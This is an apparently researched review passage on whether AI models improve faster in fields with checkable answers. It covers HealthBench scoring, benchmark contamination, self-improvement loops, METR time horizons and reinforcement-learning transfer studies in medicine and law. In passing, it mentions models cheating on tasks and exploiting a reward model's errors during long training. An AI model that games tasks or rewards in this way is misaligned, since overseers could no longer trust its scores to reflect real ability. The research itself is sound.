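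Contamination can also distort the record. If test questions, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training data, the model can score well from memory. This is a particular problem in checkable fields, because a question whose answer is a number or a single letter is especially easy to memorize. Results on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test of whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, show how much the choice of questions can matter. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company worried that models had already seen the older flaws, so it built a second version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on that version, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, so contamination may not account for the whole drop.

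Even an uncontaminated exam covers only part of a profession. *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) paired tests of recall with tests of practice in six areas and found that scores on practice were 35 to 83 points lower. Five of the six pairs compare the best published score on one test with the best on another, usually from different models. The practice score for the humanities is also old. It is o3-mini's 5.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions by specialists. The best models now score about 55% on the whole exam without tools, but the public leaderboards that report this overall figure don't give a separate score for the humanities. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, and nobody can use these leaderboards to compare progress in history with progress in physics.

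### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 to test open-ended medical answers. The benchmark contains 5,000 simulated conversations with patients or clinicians, and the model has to answer the last message in each (HLTH, 2025). A group of 262 physicians wrote the rubrics, which have 48,562 criteria in total, about ten per conversation.

Each criterion adds or deducts points. GPT-4.1 checks separately whether the answer meets each one. The score is the answer's net points divided by the total positive points available. Suppose a rubric for a patient with chest pain gives 10 points for advising an ambulance, 6 for asking about other symptoms and 4 for plain language, and deducts 8 for recommending a dose of a prescription drug. An answer that advises an ambulance, asks about other symptoms and recommends a dose, but doesn't use plain language, scores (10 + 6 − 8)/20, or 40%.

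A program runs this procedure, so HealthBench meets Wei's requirements for speed and scale. GPT-4.1's verdicts agree with physicians' verdicts about as often as physicians agree with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

HealthBench scores rose substantially at first, but OpenAI's recent models score about the same as the best model at the benchmark's release. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites published scores of 16% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 48% for GPT-4.1. The best model at release scored 60%. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), five models from GPT-5.5 to Astra score between 55.4% and 58.7%, with Astra at 56.9%. On HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, the best model at release scored 32%, and these five score between 31.1% and 34.3%.

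Those figures reflect answer length as well as medical ability, since a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. A model that writes more concisely can therefore lose points without giving worse advice. This weakens what would otherwise be strong evidence for the hypothesis, because mathematics advanced rapidly over the same 16 months. OpenAI now also publishes length-adjusted scores for HealthBench, which deduct 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and add points at the same rate for shorter answers. Astra's answers average 1,760 characters, and its adjusted score is 58.3%.

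Another possible cause is what OpenAI calls a "noise ceiling". When physicians disagree about a case, or the grading model misjudges an answer, even an ideal answer loses points. A score of 60% could then be close to the highest any model can reach. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* instead treats the low scores on the Hard subset as room for improvement. Deciding between these explanations requires an estimate of the best attainable score, for instance from answers that a panel of specialists has agreed on.

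Flathers and colleagues tested models on the part of HealthBench that concerns mental health, a field with few definite answers. Three clinicians helped select 610 conversations, and three language models from different companies graded 20 models' responses. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 17.6%, GPT-4.1 scored 51.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 62.4%, so models have improved a lot even in this field. But some of the most recent models scored lower than their predecessors. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.4 points lower than GPT-5.5, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 5.9 points lower than Kimi K2.6. Both newer models had improved on general benchmarks.

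The three graders ranked the models in nearly the same order, but the most lenient gave scores about 12 points higher on average than the strictest. Rubric scores are therefore more reliable for ranking models under one grader than for comparing a score in medicine with one in mathematics.

### Recent gains by field

HealthBench Professional, a newer OpenAI benchmark of tasks for clinicians, shows a different recent trend. In April 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reported OpenAI's scores of 46.2 for GPT-5, 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 43.7 for physicians' written answers. In its September system card, OpenAI lists 51.8 for GPT-5.5, 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 64.7 for Astra. If OpenAI scored both sets the same way, progress was slow until early 2026 and then fast. OpenAI also says gains on this benchmark predict gains on its other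 unpublished tests much better than gains on the original HealthBench do.

The setup around a model also affects its score. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of ChatGPT for medical work, almost 11 points more than it scored on its own. That gain is over five times the difference between GPT-5's and GPT-5.4's scores.

With the September figures, it's possible to compare the latest change of generation at OpenAI across fields. All the HealthBench scores here include the adjustment for length:

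| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 37.3 | 57.9 | 20.6 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research mathematics) | 83.0 | 97.6 | 14.6 |
| HealthBench Professional | 60.5 | 64.7 | 4.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 33.1 | 36.6 | 3.5 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (coding) | 72.7 | 74.1 | 1.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 94.6 | 96.0 | 1.4 |
| HealthBench | 57.0 | 58.3 | 1.3 |

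The choice of benchmarks determines whether code, the checkable field, appears to have gained more than medicine. The gain on Terminal-Bench (code) was 16 times the gain on HealthBench (medicine), but the gain on HealthBench Professional (medicine) was three times the gain on DeepSWE (code). Gains differ as widely within coding as they do between coding and medicine.

Log-odds don't resolve this. They make sense for a score that counts right and wrong answers, but a HealthBench score is a share of points, and its real maximum is unknown. They are also unstable near the top of a small test. The FrontierMath results are consistent with a set of about 41 problems, of which Astra missed one. If it had missed two, its score would have been 2.4 points lower and its log-odds 0.72 lower. That drop in log-odds is larger than the whole gain on the hypothetical law test.

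Different companies' models also have different strengths. Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 9.8 points on FrontierMath but trailed it by 7.8 on Humanity's Last Exam, although both tests have definite answers. OpenAI's launch tables contain no test devoted to law. For that subject, OpenAI offers an endorsement from Harvey, which sells legal AI and found Astra much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at complex legal tasks.

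### Where researchers have built self-improvement loops

Tan and colleagues tested the role of verification across many fields at once. They counted self-improvement loops, in which an AI system studies its own failures and uses them to change its training data, its parameters or the software around the model, then checks whether the change helped. They found 55 such loops in 22 fields and placed each field on a five-rung ladder according to how one can verify its work:

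1. A program runs a test or compares the answer with a key.
2. A simulation tests the result.
3. Someone reproduces a published finding.
4. Someone carries out a procedure with an instrument.
5. Experts apply a rubric, and there is no definite right answer.

Fifty-three of the 55 loops were on the first three rungs. Of the other two, one was in robotic manipulation, on the fourth rung, and one was in the narrow legal task of predicting the charge in a case, on the fifth. The number of known loops more than doubled in August 2026, but none of the 33 new ones was above the second rung.

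Fields where models score well might attract more loops for that reason alone. To allow for this, the researchers used partial correlation, which measures how two quantities vary together after removing the variation that a third explains. Across the 17 fields with a suitable exam score, the partial correlation between rung and number of loops was −0.67, controlling for models' scores. The correlation between scores and number of loops fell from 0.64 to 0.45 after controlling for rung, and was no longer statistically significant.

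These data don't establish that verification matters more than existing ability. With 17 fields, the approximate 95% confidence interval for the partial correlation runs from −0.26 to −0.87 for verification and from −0.06 to 0.77 for existing ability. Ignoring the signs, the two intervals overlap over most of their length.

The researchers assigned the rungs themselves, choosing a benchmark to represent each field's practice and classifying the field by how that benchmark verifies answers. An appendix justifies each choice, but other choices would be reasonable. Clinical decision support is on the fifth rung because its practice benchmark relies on an expert rubric, whereas MedQA would put it on the first. Law is also on the fifth, although a program can check a predicted charge against the real one. With so few fields, moving two or three of them could change the result noticeably. Having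 independent raters assign the rungs without seeing the number of loops could show how much the result depends on these choices.

Even if the correlation is reliable, it would only describe where people build loops and wouldn't measure how much models improved. A loop needs some way to tell whether a change helped, so researchers unsurprisingly build them mostly where a program can do the checking. The result supports one step in the hypothesis, that easy checks make this kind of training practical.

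On ability, the same data partly go against the hypothesis. Models scored between 67.8% and 80.8% on exams in economics, clinical decision support, law, history and philosophy. These five fields have almost no loops, yet the scores are comparable to those in fields where loops have worked. But the exams test recall, and Tan and colleagues treat the scores as an upper limit on ability.

### Differences between tasks in one field

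Comparing tasks within one field avoids some of the problems of comparing whole professions. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, has a large collection of software tasks and knows or estimates how long a human expert needs for each. For each model, it fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human completion time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

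An analyst used METR's records to investigate why some tasks are much easier or harder for models than their length suggests. If the curve predicts that a model will complete a two-hour task 40% of the time, but the model succeeds 70% of the time, the task's residual is +0.30. The analyst averaged these residuals over four models, two each from Anthropic and OpenAI. GPT-5.4 then explored each task's environment and rated the task on about 25 properties, including whether an agent (a model that acts through software tools) could easily check its own score, whether the task resembled common training material, and whether it required new ideas.

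The analyst had named three properties in advance as most promising, but none predicted the residuals. The effects were small, the confidence intervals were wide, and one effect was in the opposite direction from the one expected. In a longer list, the only property to reach statistical significance was whether an agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew, and it barely did so, on one of three measures.

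The analyst still believes that models have a marked advantage on some kinds of task, and attributes the null result mainly to the method. GPT-5.4's ratings may have been poor, and yes-or-no ratings discard information. METR's human completion times are imprecise, and a model that cheats on a task scores zero even if it could have solved it honestly. Most importantly, METR can grade every task in the collection automatically. The tasks therefore vary little in the property that matters most to the verifiability hypothesis, so the null result is only weak evidence against it. The ratings also concerned what an agent could check while working, which can differ from what a developer could check during training.

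### Growth rates and levels

Human completion time could provide the common unit that percentage scores lack, since an hour of expert work means roughly the same thing in accounting as in programming. METR compared time horizons across fields in 2025. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* summarizes the comparison as showing that horizons grew exponentially at similar rates in other fields, but differed in absolute level. METR expects horizons to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

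Similar growth rates would count against the claim that checkable fields improve faster, but those fields could still have a large and lasting lead. Suppose models can handle ten-hour tasks in one field and ten-minute tasks in another, a gap of about six doublings. If task length doubles every four months in both fields, the second will reach the first's present level in about two years, but by then task length in the first will also have grown by a factor of about 60.

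A field can enter this comparison only if researchers can score its tasks and time people doing them, which excludes much professional work. METR notes that its tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, with success criteria that a program can apply. Its agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Since then, even the software record has been close to the limit of what the method can measure.

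Testing another hundred models would measure each field's gain more precisely, but it would still be hard to tell whether checkable answers caused the gain, because the number of fields to compare would stay the same. Fields with checkable answers also tend to have formal reasoning, heavy investment and complete written questions, so a researcher who measures only one of these may credit it with the effects of the others. Investment can also make a field's answers easier to check, because a company that has decided to invest in a field will pay people to write answer keys and tests for it.

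An experiment can change how answers are graded while keeping the field the same. For example, a researcher could train two copies of one model on the same medical questions, one with the correct answer key and the other with the answers shuffled. Because the subject, text and spending would be the same for both, any consistent difference between the copies would come from the grading.

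## Training experiments: does reinforcement learning on mathematics and code help in medicine and law?

RLVR could help in medicine and law even if nobody can build a good grader for them, because training on mathematics and code might make a model reason better in general. If it does, fields with checkable answers would have little lasting advantage. Ord expects little of this transfer between fields. Researchers measure transfer by training a model on problems from one field and comparing its scores in other fields before and after.

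### Eighteen published models

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested models on both medicine and law. They first compared 18 openly available models, of 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, with their base models on 16 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks cover mathematics, seven cover code, and five are tests they call knowledge-intensive: MedQA, PubMedQA (questions about biomedical research), LegalBench (legal reasoning tasks), FinBench (financial problems) and TabFact (judging whether a statement agrees with a table).

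Models that their developers had trained on mathematics, code or both gained an average of 11.08 points in mathematics and 5.82 in code, but lost 0.27 points on the knowledge-intensive tests. Across all 18 models, scores rose by 2.87 points on tests in the field a model was trained on and fell by 3.19 points on the other tests.

A few extreme results have a large effect on these averages. Fourteen of the models had trained on mathematics, code or both. For those 14, the published scores give these changes in percentage points:

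| Test | Mean change | Median change | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (contest mathematics) | +10.2 | +2.1 | 11 of 14 |
| PubMedQA | +5.2 | +0.4 | 8 of 14 |
| MedQA | +1.5 | −0.6 | 7 of 14 |
| LegalBench | −4.7 | +0.2 | 8 of 14 |

The typical model gained about two points in contest mathematics and almost nothing in medicine or law. The gain in mathematics is still larger, but the gap is much smaller than the averages suggest. Five of the 14 models share one base model, so their results are not independent.

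Many of the extreme scores probably reflect the format of the answers. TabFact questions have two possible answers, so guessing should score about 50%. One model with 8 billion parameters fell from 64.2% to 7.1% on TabFact after training on mathematics and code, and from 26.6% to 2.5% on MedQA. It more likely stopped giving answers in a form the grader could read than forgot that much medicine. The same fault before training can produce false gains. A Qwen coding model with 14 billion parameters scored 4.3% on TabFact before reinforcement learning and 64.7% afterwards, and its MedQA score rose from 5.2% to 40.1%. The averages include both increases as benefits of training on code.

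### One model, three training sets

The developers of the 18 models had used different data and settings, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, each on 40,000 problems from either mathematics, code or knowledge-intensive subjects. For the knowledge-intensive set, they used a language model to remove any question that involved mathematics or code or that only asked for a fact. They trained all three copies using GRPO with the same settings and pass-or-fail rewards.

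These are the scores, in percent, on the tests that matter most here:

| Test | Before | After mathematics | After code | After knowledge-intensive questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.2 | 87.1 | 84.7 | 85.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 27.9 | 31.9 | 29.6 | 32.3 |
| PubMedQA | 61.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 |
| MedQA | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
| LegalBench | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
| FinBench | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |

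The copy that practiced mathematics gained 3.13 points across the mathematics tests and lost 1.81 points across all the others. One of its two medical scores rose and the other fell, and its legal score hardly changed. Among the knowledge-intensive tests, it lost the most in finance.

The copy trained on knowledge-intensive questions did worse on the knowledge-intensive tests and better in mathematics, and both changes were statistically significant. Yet its average reward rose by 71% during training, compared with 9.7% for the mathematics copy. So it learned to answer the kind of question it was trained on, but didn't improve on the tests meant to represent the same field.

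Hu and colleagues suggest that practice in knowledge-intensive reasoning carries over to mathematics because such reasoning contains the elements of mathematical reasoning, but that its subfields have too little in common to help one another. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve up to 100 tasks from each benchmark and GPT-4o label each step of the solutions as planning, execution, checking and so on. They then calculated how much the mix of steps differed between benchmarks, with 0 meaning no difference. The difference averaged 0.19 for pairs of knowledge-intensive benchmarks, 0.15 for mathematics pairs and 0.14 for coding pairs. Such a small contrast hardly explains why practice helped in mathematics and hurt in the knowledge-intensive fields.

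A simpler explanation may be that practice taught the model to answer in a way that suited the grader for the knowledge-intensive questions but not the graders of the five tests. The grader for the knowledge-intensive questions required an answer to match stored text.

The paper also cites its 18 published models as evidence that knowledge-intensive training helps in mathematics, with an average gain of 21.40 points. The individual scores cast doubt on this. Of the two models trained in finance, one fell from 67.5% to 22.1% on AIME 2024 and the other stayed at 2.9%. A model trained with reinforcement learning to follow instructions rose from 2.9% to 56.2%. That training alone is unlikely to explain the gain, so its developers had probably given it other training too.

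Repeated runs show how uncertain the small changes are. Hu and colleagues also did a longer run on the mathematics data and tested the model after one pass through the problems, when the published settings imply it should match the model from the main experiment. It scored 72.6% on MATH-500 and 30.8% on MedQA, whereas the main run had scored 87.1% and 23.3%. MedQA accuracy therefore rose in the longer run and fell in the main one, and the 7.5-point gap between them is larger than the effect of training in either.

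The researchers also repeated the mathematics training on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Its MedQA score rose from 20.1% to 53.5%, and its average score outside mathematics rose by a statistically significant 1.41 points. They count this run as support for their conclusion because mathematics gained 5.06 points more than the other fields. The medical result alone is evidence against that conclusion. But the model's starting MedQA score was below the score expected from guessing, so the mathematics training may mainly have taught it to give readable answers.

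### The study varied structure, not checkability

Hu and colleagues divide fields into structured ones, where solutions follow deterministic steps in a precise notation, and unstructured ones, where a solver has to interpret ambiguous or incomplete information. This is close to dividing fields by how formalizable they are. Their division has little to do with verifiability, because the medical and legal tests had reference answers, as the mathematics tests did.

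The training sets were also about equally checkable. The researchers inspected a sample of 100 training examples by hand and found that the reward was correct for 94% of the mathematics problems, 99% of the coding problems and 97% of the knowledge-intensive questions. If an accurate automatic grader were enough, the knowledge-intensive copy should have improved in its own field roughly as much as the mathematics copy did in mathematics. Taken at face value, the result is evidence that formal structure matters more than checkability.

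It deserves less weight than that for two reasons. The training questions came from many subjects, so very few of them may have covered medicine, law or finance. And a model with 1.5 billion parameters stores few facts, which training in reasoning can't supply. Its MedQA score started close to chance.

The starting model had also already learned to reason. DeepSeek had made it by distilling the much larger R1 into a small Qwen model, which is why it could solve 84.2% of MATH-500 before the experiment began. The experiment could therefore measure only the effect of further training, because any benefit to medicine and law from the earlier reasoning training was already included in the baseline.

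### Reinforcement learning compared with imitation

A larger model without this earlier reasoning training did improve slightly on a medical test. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, which has 14 billion parameters, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. The other two learned by distillation, imitating solutions written by a model with 32 billion parameters. These solutions included extended reasoning for one copy but not for the other. The researchers kept only solutions that reached the right answer, so all three copies depended on the same answer key.

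The table compares the reinforcement learning copy with the one that imitated extended reasoning (scores in percent):

| Test | Before | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
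| HaluEval (detecting false statements) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

HeadQA consists of multiple-choice questions from exams that certify healthcare specialists in subjects including medicine, nursing and pharmacology. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the HeadQA score by only 2.6 points, compared with 42.7 points on AIME. This is one result from one training run, and the study did not test law.

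Imitation raised the AIME score almost as much as reinforcement learning did, but lowered scores in code, healthcare and instruction following. Huan and colleagues attribute this to how far each method moves the model from its earlier behavior. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on answers it wrote itself, which mostly strengthens some of its existing habits. In imitation, it has to reproduce another model's writing token by token, including phrasing unrelated to the problem.

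To check this explanation, the researchers measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as a model's next-token predictions move away from the base model's. On instruction-following tasks, it was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 for the copy that imitated solutions without extended reasoning. They also asked for a resignation email with a title in double angle brackets. The model trained with reinforcement learning departed from the base model's preferred wording at 14 tokens. An imitation-trained model did so at 158, many of them deliberation words such as "wait" and "alternatively".

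Some of the damage probably comes from format again. A fall from 35.7% to 2.3% on HaluEval suggests that the model produced long reasoning without ever giving the expected answer. Even so, imitation could make expertise more uneven even if answers in every field were equally easy to check. A developer who builds a mathematics model by distillation may damage its performance elsewhere, creating a gap between fields that reinforcement learning might have avoided.

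Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 published models with their base models. Their index of transfer divides a model's average relative gain on other tests by its average relative gain in mathematics. The index can be misleading when a base score is very low. On a planning test, the copy that imitated solutions without extended reasoning rose from 10.7% to 69.3%, a relative gain of 548%. This gave it an index of 741.5, compared with 79.6 for the copy trained with reinforcement learning, although it had become worse at coding and on the healthcare exams.

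The paper also misreports the reinforcement learning copy's average across four tests of reasoning outside mathematics as 60.0%. The four scores average 51.0%, which is still higher than the best imitation copy's 45.3%.

### Which fields gain from practice elsewhere

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested transfer between six fields: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and simulation (predicting what code does without running it). They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 examples from one field at a time, and then on all 18,000 together. The examples came from Guru, their collection of 92,000. Every example has an automatic pass-or-fail reward, though in science a small language model judges whether an answer agrees with the reference.

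The model got better at mathematics, code and science when it was trained on other fields, but it improved meaningfully at logic puzzles, simulation and tables only when it was trained on them. The pattern was much the same at both model sizes.

Results on logic puzzles count against a simple version of either explanation. These puzzles have fixed rules and answers that a program can check, yet training on mathematics did little to help models solve them. In a zebra puzzle, for example, the solver works out from a list of clues who lives in which house. Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B, which other researchers had trained on mathematics, scored 47.5% on AIME 2024 and 0.5% on zebra puzzles. Guru-32B, which was trained on all six fields, scored 34.9% on AIME 2024 and 45.2% on zebra puzzles. Open-Reasoner-Zero's low puzzle score may again partly reflect answers in the wrong format, and Guru-32B had practiced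 on puzzles of this kind.

Cheng and colleagues propose that the base model was pretrained on a lot of mathematics, code and science, so reinforcement learning in almost any of these fields can bring out knowledge it already has. In their account, logic puzzles and the other less familiar tasks require it to learn something new. This is the rival explanation, that expertise depends on how much text is available. The researchers didn't measure or vary how much text of each kind the model was trained on, so this explanation is their interpretation of the results.

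Difficulty could explain part of the pattern. Within mathematics and code, easy tests gained more than hard ones from training in other fields, and some of the tests with the lowest starting scores are in the fields that gained little. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the smaller model either on the full range of mathematics problems or mainly on the hard ones. Training mainly on hard problems led to a higher score on AIME 2024 (21.7% versus 15.8%) but a lower one on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises (73.1% versus 82.3%). Training for the hardest contests may therefore transfer less to other fields.

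Neither medicine nor law was among the six fields. Both have many textbooks, journals and court decisions, so if exposure in pretraining determines which fields gain, both should benefit from training on mathematics. The median changes among the 18 published models were near zero, which doesn't support that prediction.

Guru also adds to the debate over whether RLVR gives a model new abilities. On AIME 2024, the smaller base model caught up with its trained version at 64 attempts per problem, as Yue and colleagues' results would suggest. The larger base model never caught up, and on zebra puzzles the trained models kept their lead at both sizes. Direct practice may therefore help a model more in a field it hardly knows than in one it has read about at length.

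### Changing the questions and the reward separately

All these experiments used automatic checks against reference answers or tests, so they can't show what happens when a developer replaces the check with a judgment. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the training questions and the kind of reward independently. They used the same algorithm to train copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 5,000 prompts each.

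The prompts were contest mathematics problems, questions with reference answers from many subjects, or ordinary requests to a chatbot. The reward came either from a verifier with reference answers or from a reward model, which never saw them. The main results, in percent, were:

| Training prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
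| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Many subjects | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge, here another language model, prefers a response to one by GPT-4 Turbo, with an adjustment for length.

The copy trained on chat did about as well in mathematics and code as the one trained on mathematics with known answers, even though only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. This poses a problem for the verifiability hypothesis, since a reward model's scores worked almost as well as an exact check. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may have learned to recognize correct reasoning. It would then serve as an imperfect checker, which in theory can still improve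 a model.

The experiment was short, however, and most of the gains came early. The MATH-500 score reached 76.4% with 1,000 chat prompts and rose by less than three more points with 5,000. Such training probably makes existing skills more reliable, and a rough signal may be enough for that. It is less clear whether a reward model would work as well as an answer key in the much longer training that companies use, which gives a model more time to find and exploit the reward model's errors. On recent AIME exams, training with the verifier led to a slightly higher score than training with the reward model on the same mathematics prompts, 14.3% against 12.5%. But two runs of another setup in the study differed by 1.5 points when only the random seed changed, so this gap could be due to chance.

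Conversation showed a much larger difference. Copies trained with a verifier reached at most 35.1% on AlpacaEval, while copies trained with the reward model scored higher as the share of open-ended prompts rose. More checkable data didn't close the gap, since General-Reasoner-4B, a published model trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts, scored 30.3%. When Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced the original judge, all the scores fell, but the chat copy still led the mathematics copy by 21.9% to 8.9%.

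The gains from verified mathematics did plateau on open-ended tasks, as the hypothesis predicts. But these tasks were general conversation, and a judge's preference for an answer indicates how much people might like it, not whether its medical advice is safe or its reading of a statute is right. The reward model had also learned from people's preferences, and AlpacaEval measures something very similar, so training with this reward is partly practice for the test.

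A developer can use both kinds of training on the same model. A copy trained first on mathematics with the verifier and then on chat with the reward model scored 83.2% on MATH-500 and 48.8% on AlpacaEval. Commercial models often use both stages, which makes it difficult to trace a medical or legal skill to either one.

### Why the results differ

Model size doesn't explain much of the disagreement, because larger and smaller models mostly behaved alike within each study. Yin and colleagues found the same pattern in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and in Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion. The pattern Cheng and colleagues found also appeared at both sizes they tested, 7 and 32 billion. Hu and colleagues also found that transfer didn't improve with size, but their comparison is unreliable because they report the change outside one 7-billion-parameter model's field of training as −23.31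 points in one table and −38.80 in another.

Comparisons between studies are more compatible with an effect of model size. Three Qwen3 models started with similar scores on GPQA Diamond and were trained on mathematics with a check on the final answer. The 4-billion-parameter model's score stayed at 43.4%, while the 8-billion model's rose from 40.9% to 43.4% and the 14-billion model's rose from 42.6% to 57.7%. But during training, Huan and colleagues gave the largest model about nine times as many problems and let it write roughly five times as much per answer, and either difference could account for its larger gain.

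The base model matters more, because a model straight from pretraining often fails to finish its answer or put it in the expected place, and it can learn to do both from practice in any subject. On Arena-Hard, a second conversation test, Qwen3-4B-Base hit the length limit in 25.6% of its responses before training on mathematics and in 3.2% afterward. Its AlpacaEval score rose by 25.6 points over the same training. The Llama model in that study had already learned to follow instructions, and the same training raised its AlpacaEval score by only 2.5 points. Much of the apparent transfer of reasoning in the Qwen models may therefore come from learning how to answer a question.

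Scoring rules can have effects just as large. When Yin and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B-Base on a set of programming exercises, it scored 9.8% because it wrote many line breaks incorrectly. Correcting them automatically raised the score to 43.1% without any training. The researchers also separated formatting errors from reasoning errors on MATH-500 and found that training reduced reasoning errors from 26.6% to about 20% of the problems, so the improvement was real, at least in mathematics. None of the published medical and legal results includes a similar breakdown.

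The medical and legal scores least likely to suffer from format problems come from DeepCoder-14B, one of the 18 published models, whose base model already scored well on both subjects. After training on code, its score rose from 78.1% to 79.1% on MedQA and from 81.9% to 82.1% on LegalBench, but fell from 40.0% to 35.7% on LiveCodeBench, the coding test. Since the tests recorded no clear gain in coding, they can't show whether such a gain would have carried over to medicine or law.

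The content of the questions may matter more than ease of checking, model size or starting point. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, one training run raised a model's score by 15.1 points on GPQA Diamond, a science test, and by 2.6 on HeadQA, a healthcare test. Both tests are multiple-choice with answer keys, and the same model took both, so none of those three factors can explain the difference. The science questions may require more of the calculation that the model had practiced, and the healthcare questions more factual knowledge. This may also be why o1 gained more in physics than in biology.

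## Training experiments with answer keys, model graders and rubrics in medicine and law

If AI lags in medicine and law because answers are hard to check, it should improve faster in those fields when developers supply a substitute check. The strictest substitute is an answer key for exam questions. A looser one is a language model that compares each response with an expert's answer. A rubric is looser still, and a language model can apply it even when a question has no single correct answer.

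A higher score after such training isn't enough to support the hypothesis, because a model might improve just from seeing more medical questions. A fairer comparison is with supervised training on the same material, in which the model learns to reproduce answers it is given and gets no score for its own.

### Answer keys in medicine

In *Med-RLVR*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train the 3-billion-parameter base model Qwen2.5-3B on 10,178 MedQA questions. A response earned 1 point for the correct letter, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for ignoring the required format. They trained another copy of the model on the same answers with supervised learning. The two copies scored about the same on new MedQA questions, but the reinforcement learning copy scored about 8 percentage points higher on 818 health questions from a different test.

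Some of that advantage may come from test-time compute, because the supervised copy had learned to give only an answer, while the other copy wrote out its reasoning first. The experiment can't separate the benefit of the check from the benefit of reasoning before answering.

A stronger study compares models that all reason. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Distillation*, trained two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on 19,178 multiple-choice questions from MedQA and MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The reward was 1 for a correct letter and 0 otherwise, and training amounted to about one pass through the questions. Scores, in percent, rose on all six tests:

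| Test | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 58.7 | 76.2 | 78.4 | 87.5 |
| MedMCQA | 56.2 | 64.5 | 72.5 | 75.1 |
| PubMedQA | 75.2 | 80.4 | 78.5 | 80.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (medical questions) | 58.7 | 66.7 | 74.5 | 79.6 |
| GPQA (medical questions) | 42.7 | 58.4 | 55.7 | 77.5 |
| MedXpertQA (difficult clinical cases) | 13.0 | 22.1 | 21.3 | 32.6 |

Only MedQA and MedMCQA share their source with the training questions, so the gains extended beyond familiar exams. The smaller model averaged 61.4% across the six tests. HuatuoGPT-o1, which other researchers built from the same Llama model, averaged 58.0%, and m1, a model of similar size, averaged 58.8%. Both had learned from reasoning written by stronger models. Training with only an answer key therefore worked at least as well as training on a stronger model's reasoning.

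In Hu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, training on knowledge-intensive questions lowered a small model's MedQA score. The results may differ because Liu and colleagues started with a larger model that already had a good deal of medical knowledge and trained it only on medical questions.

A small number of training questions was enough for most of the improvement. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 50.8% before training. A separate run on 1,200 MedQA questions raised its average to 59.0%, more than three-quarters of the gain that the final model achieved with 16 times as many questions. This suggests that the training mostly made existing knowledge more reliable. A model trained only on questions that the starting model had answered correctly in all five attempts still beat HuatuoGPT-o1 on MedXpertQA. Liu and colleagues caution that a high score on these tests may therefore not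 reflect genuine reasoning.

The quality of the questions also mattered. A program had created the PubMedQA training questions from article abstracts and chosen the answers by looking for negation words. Doubling these questions from 1,200 to 2,400 left the average score almost unchanged (55.7% to 55.6%), while doubling the MedQA questions raised it from 59.0% to 59.9%. So adding automatically checkable questions is of limited use if the model learns little from them or the answer key is unreliable.

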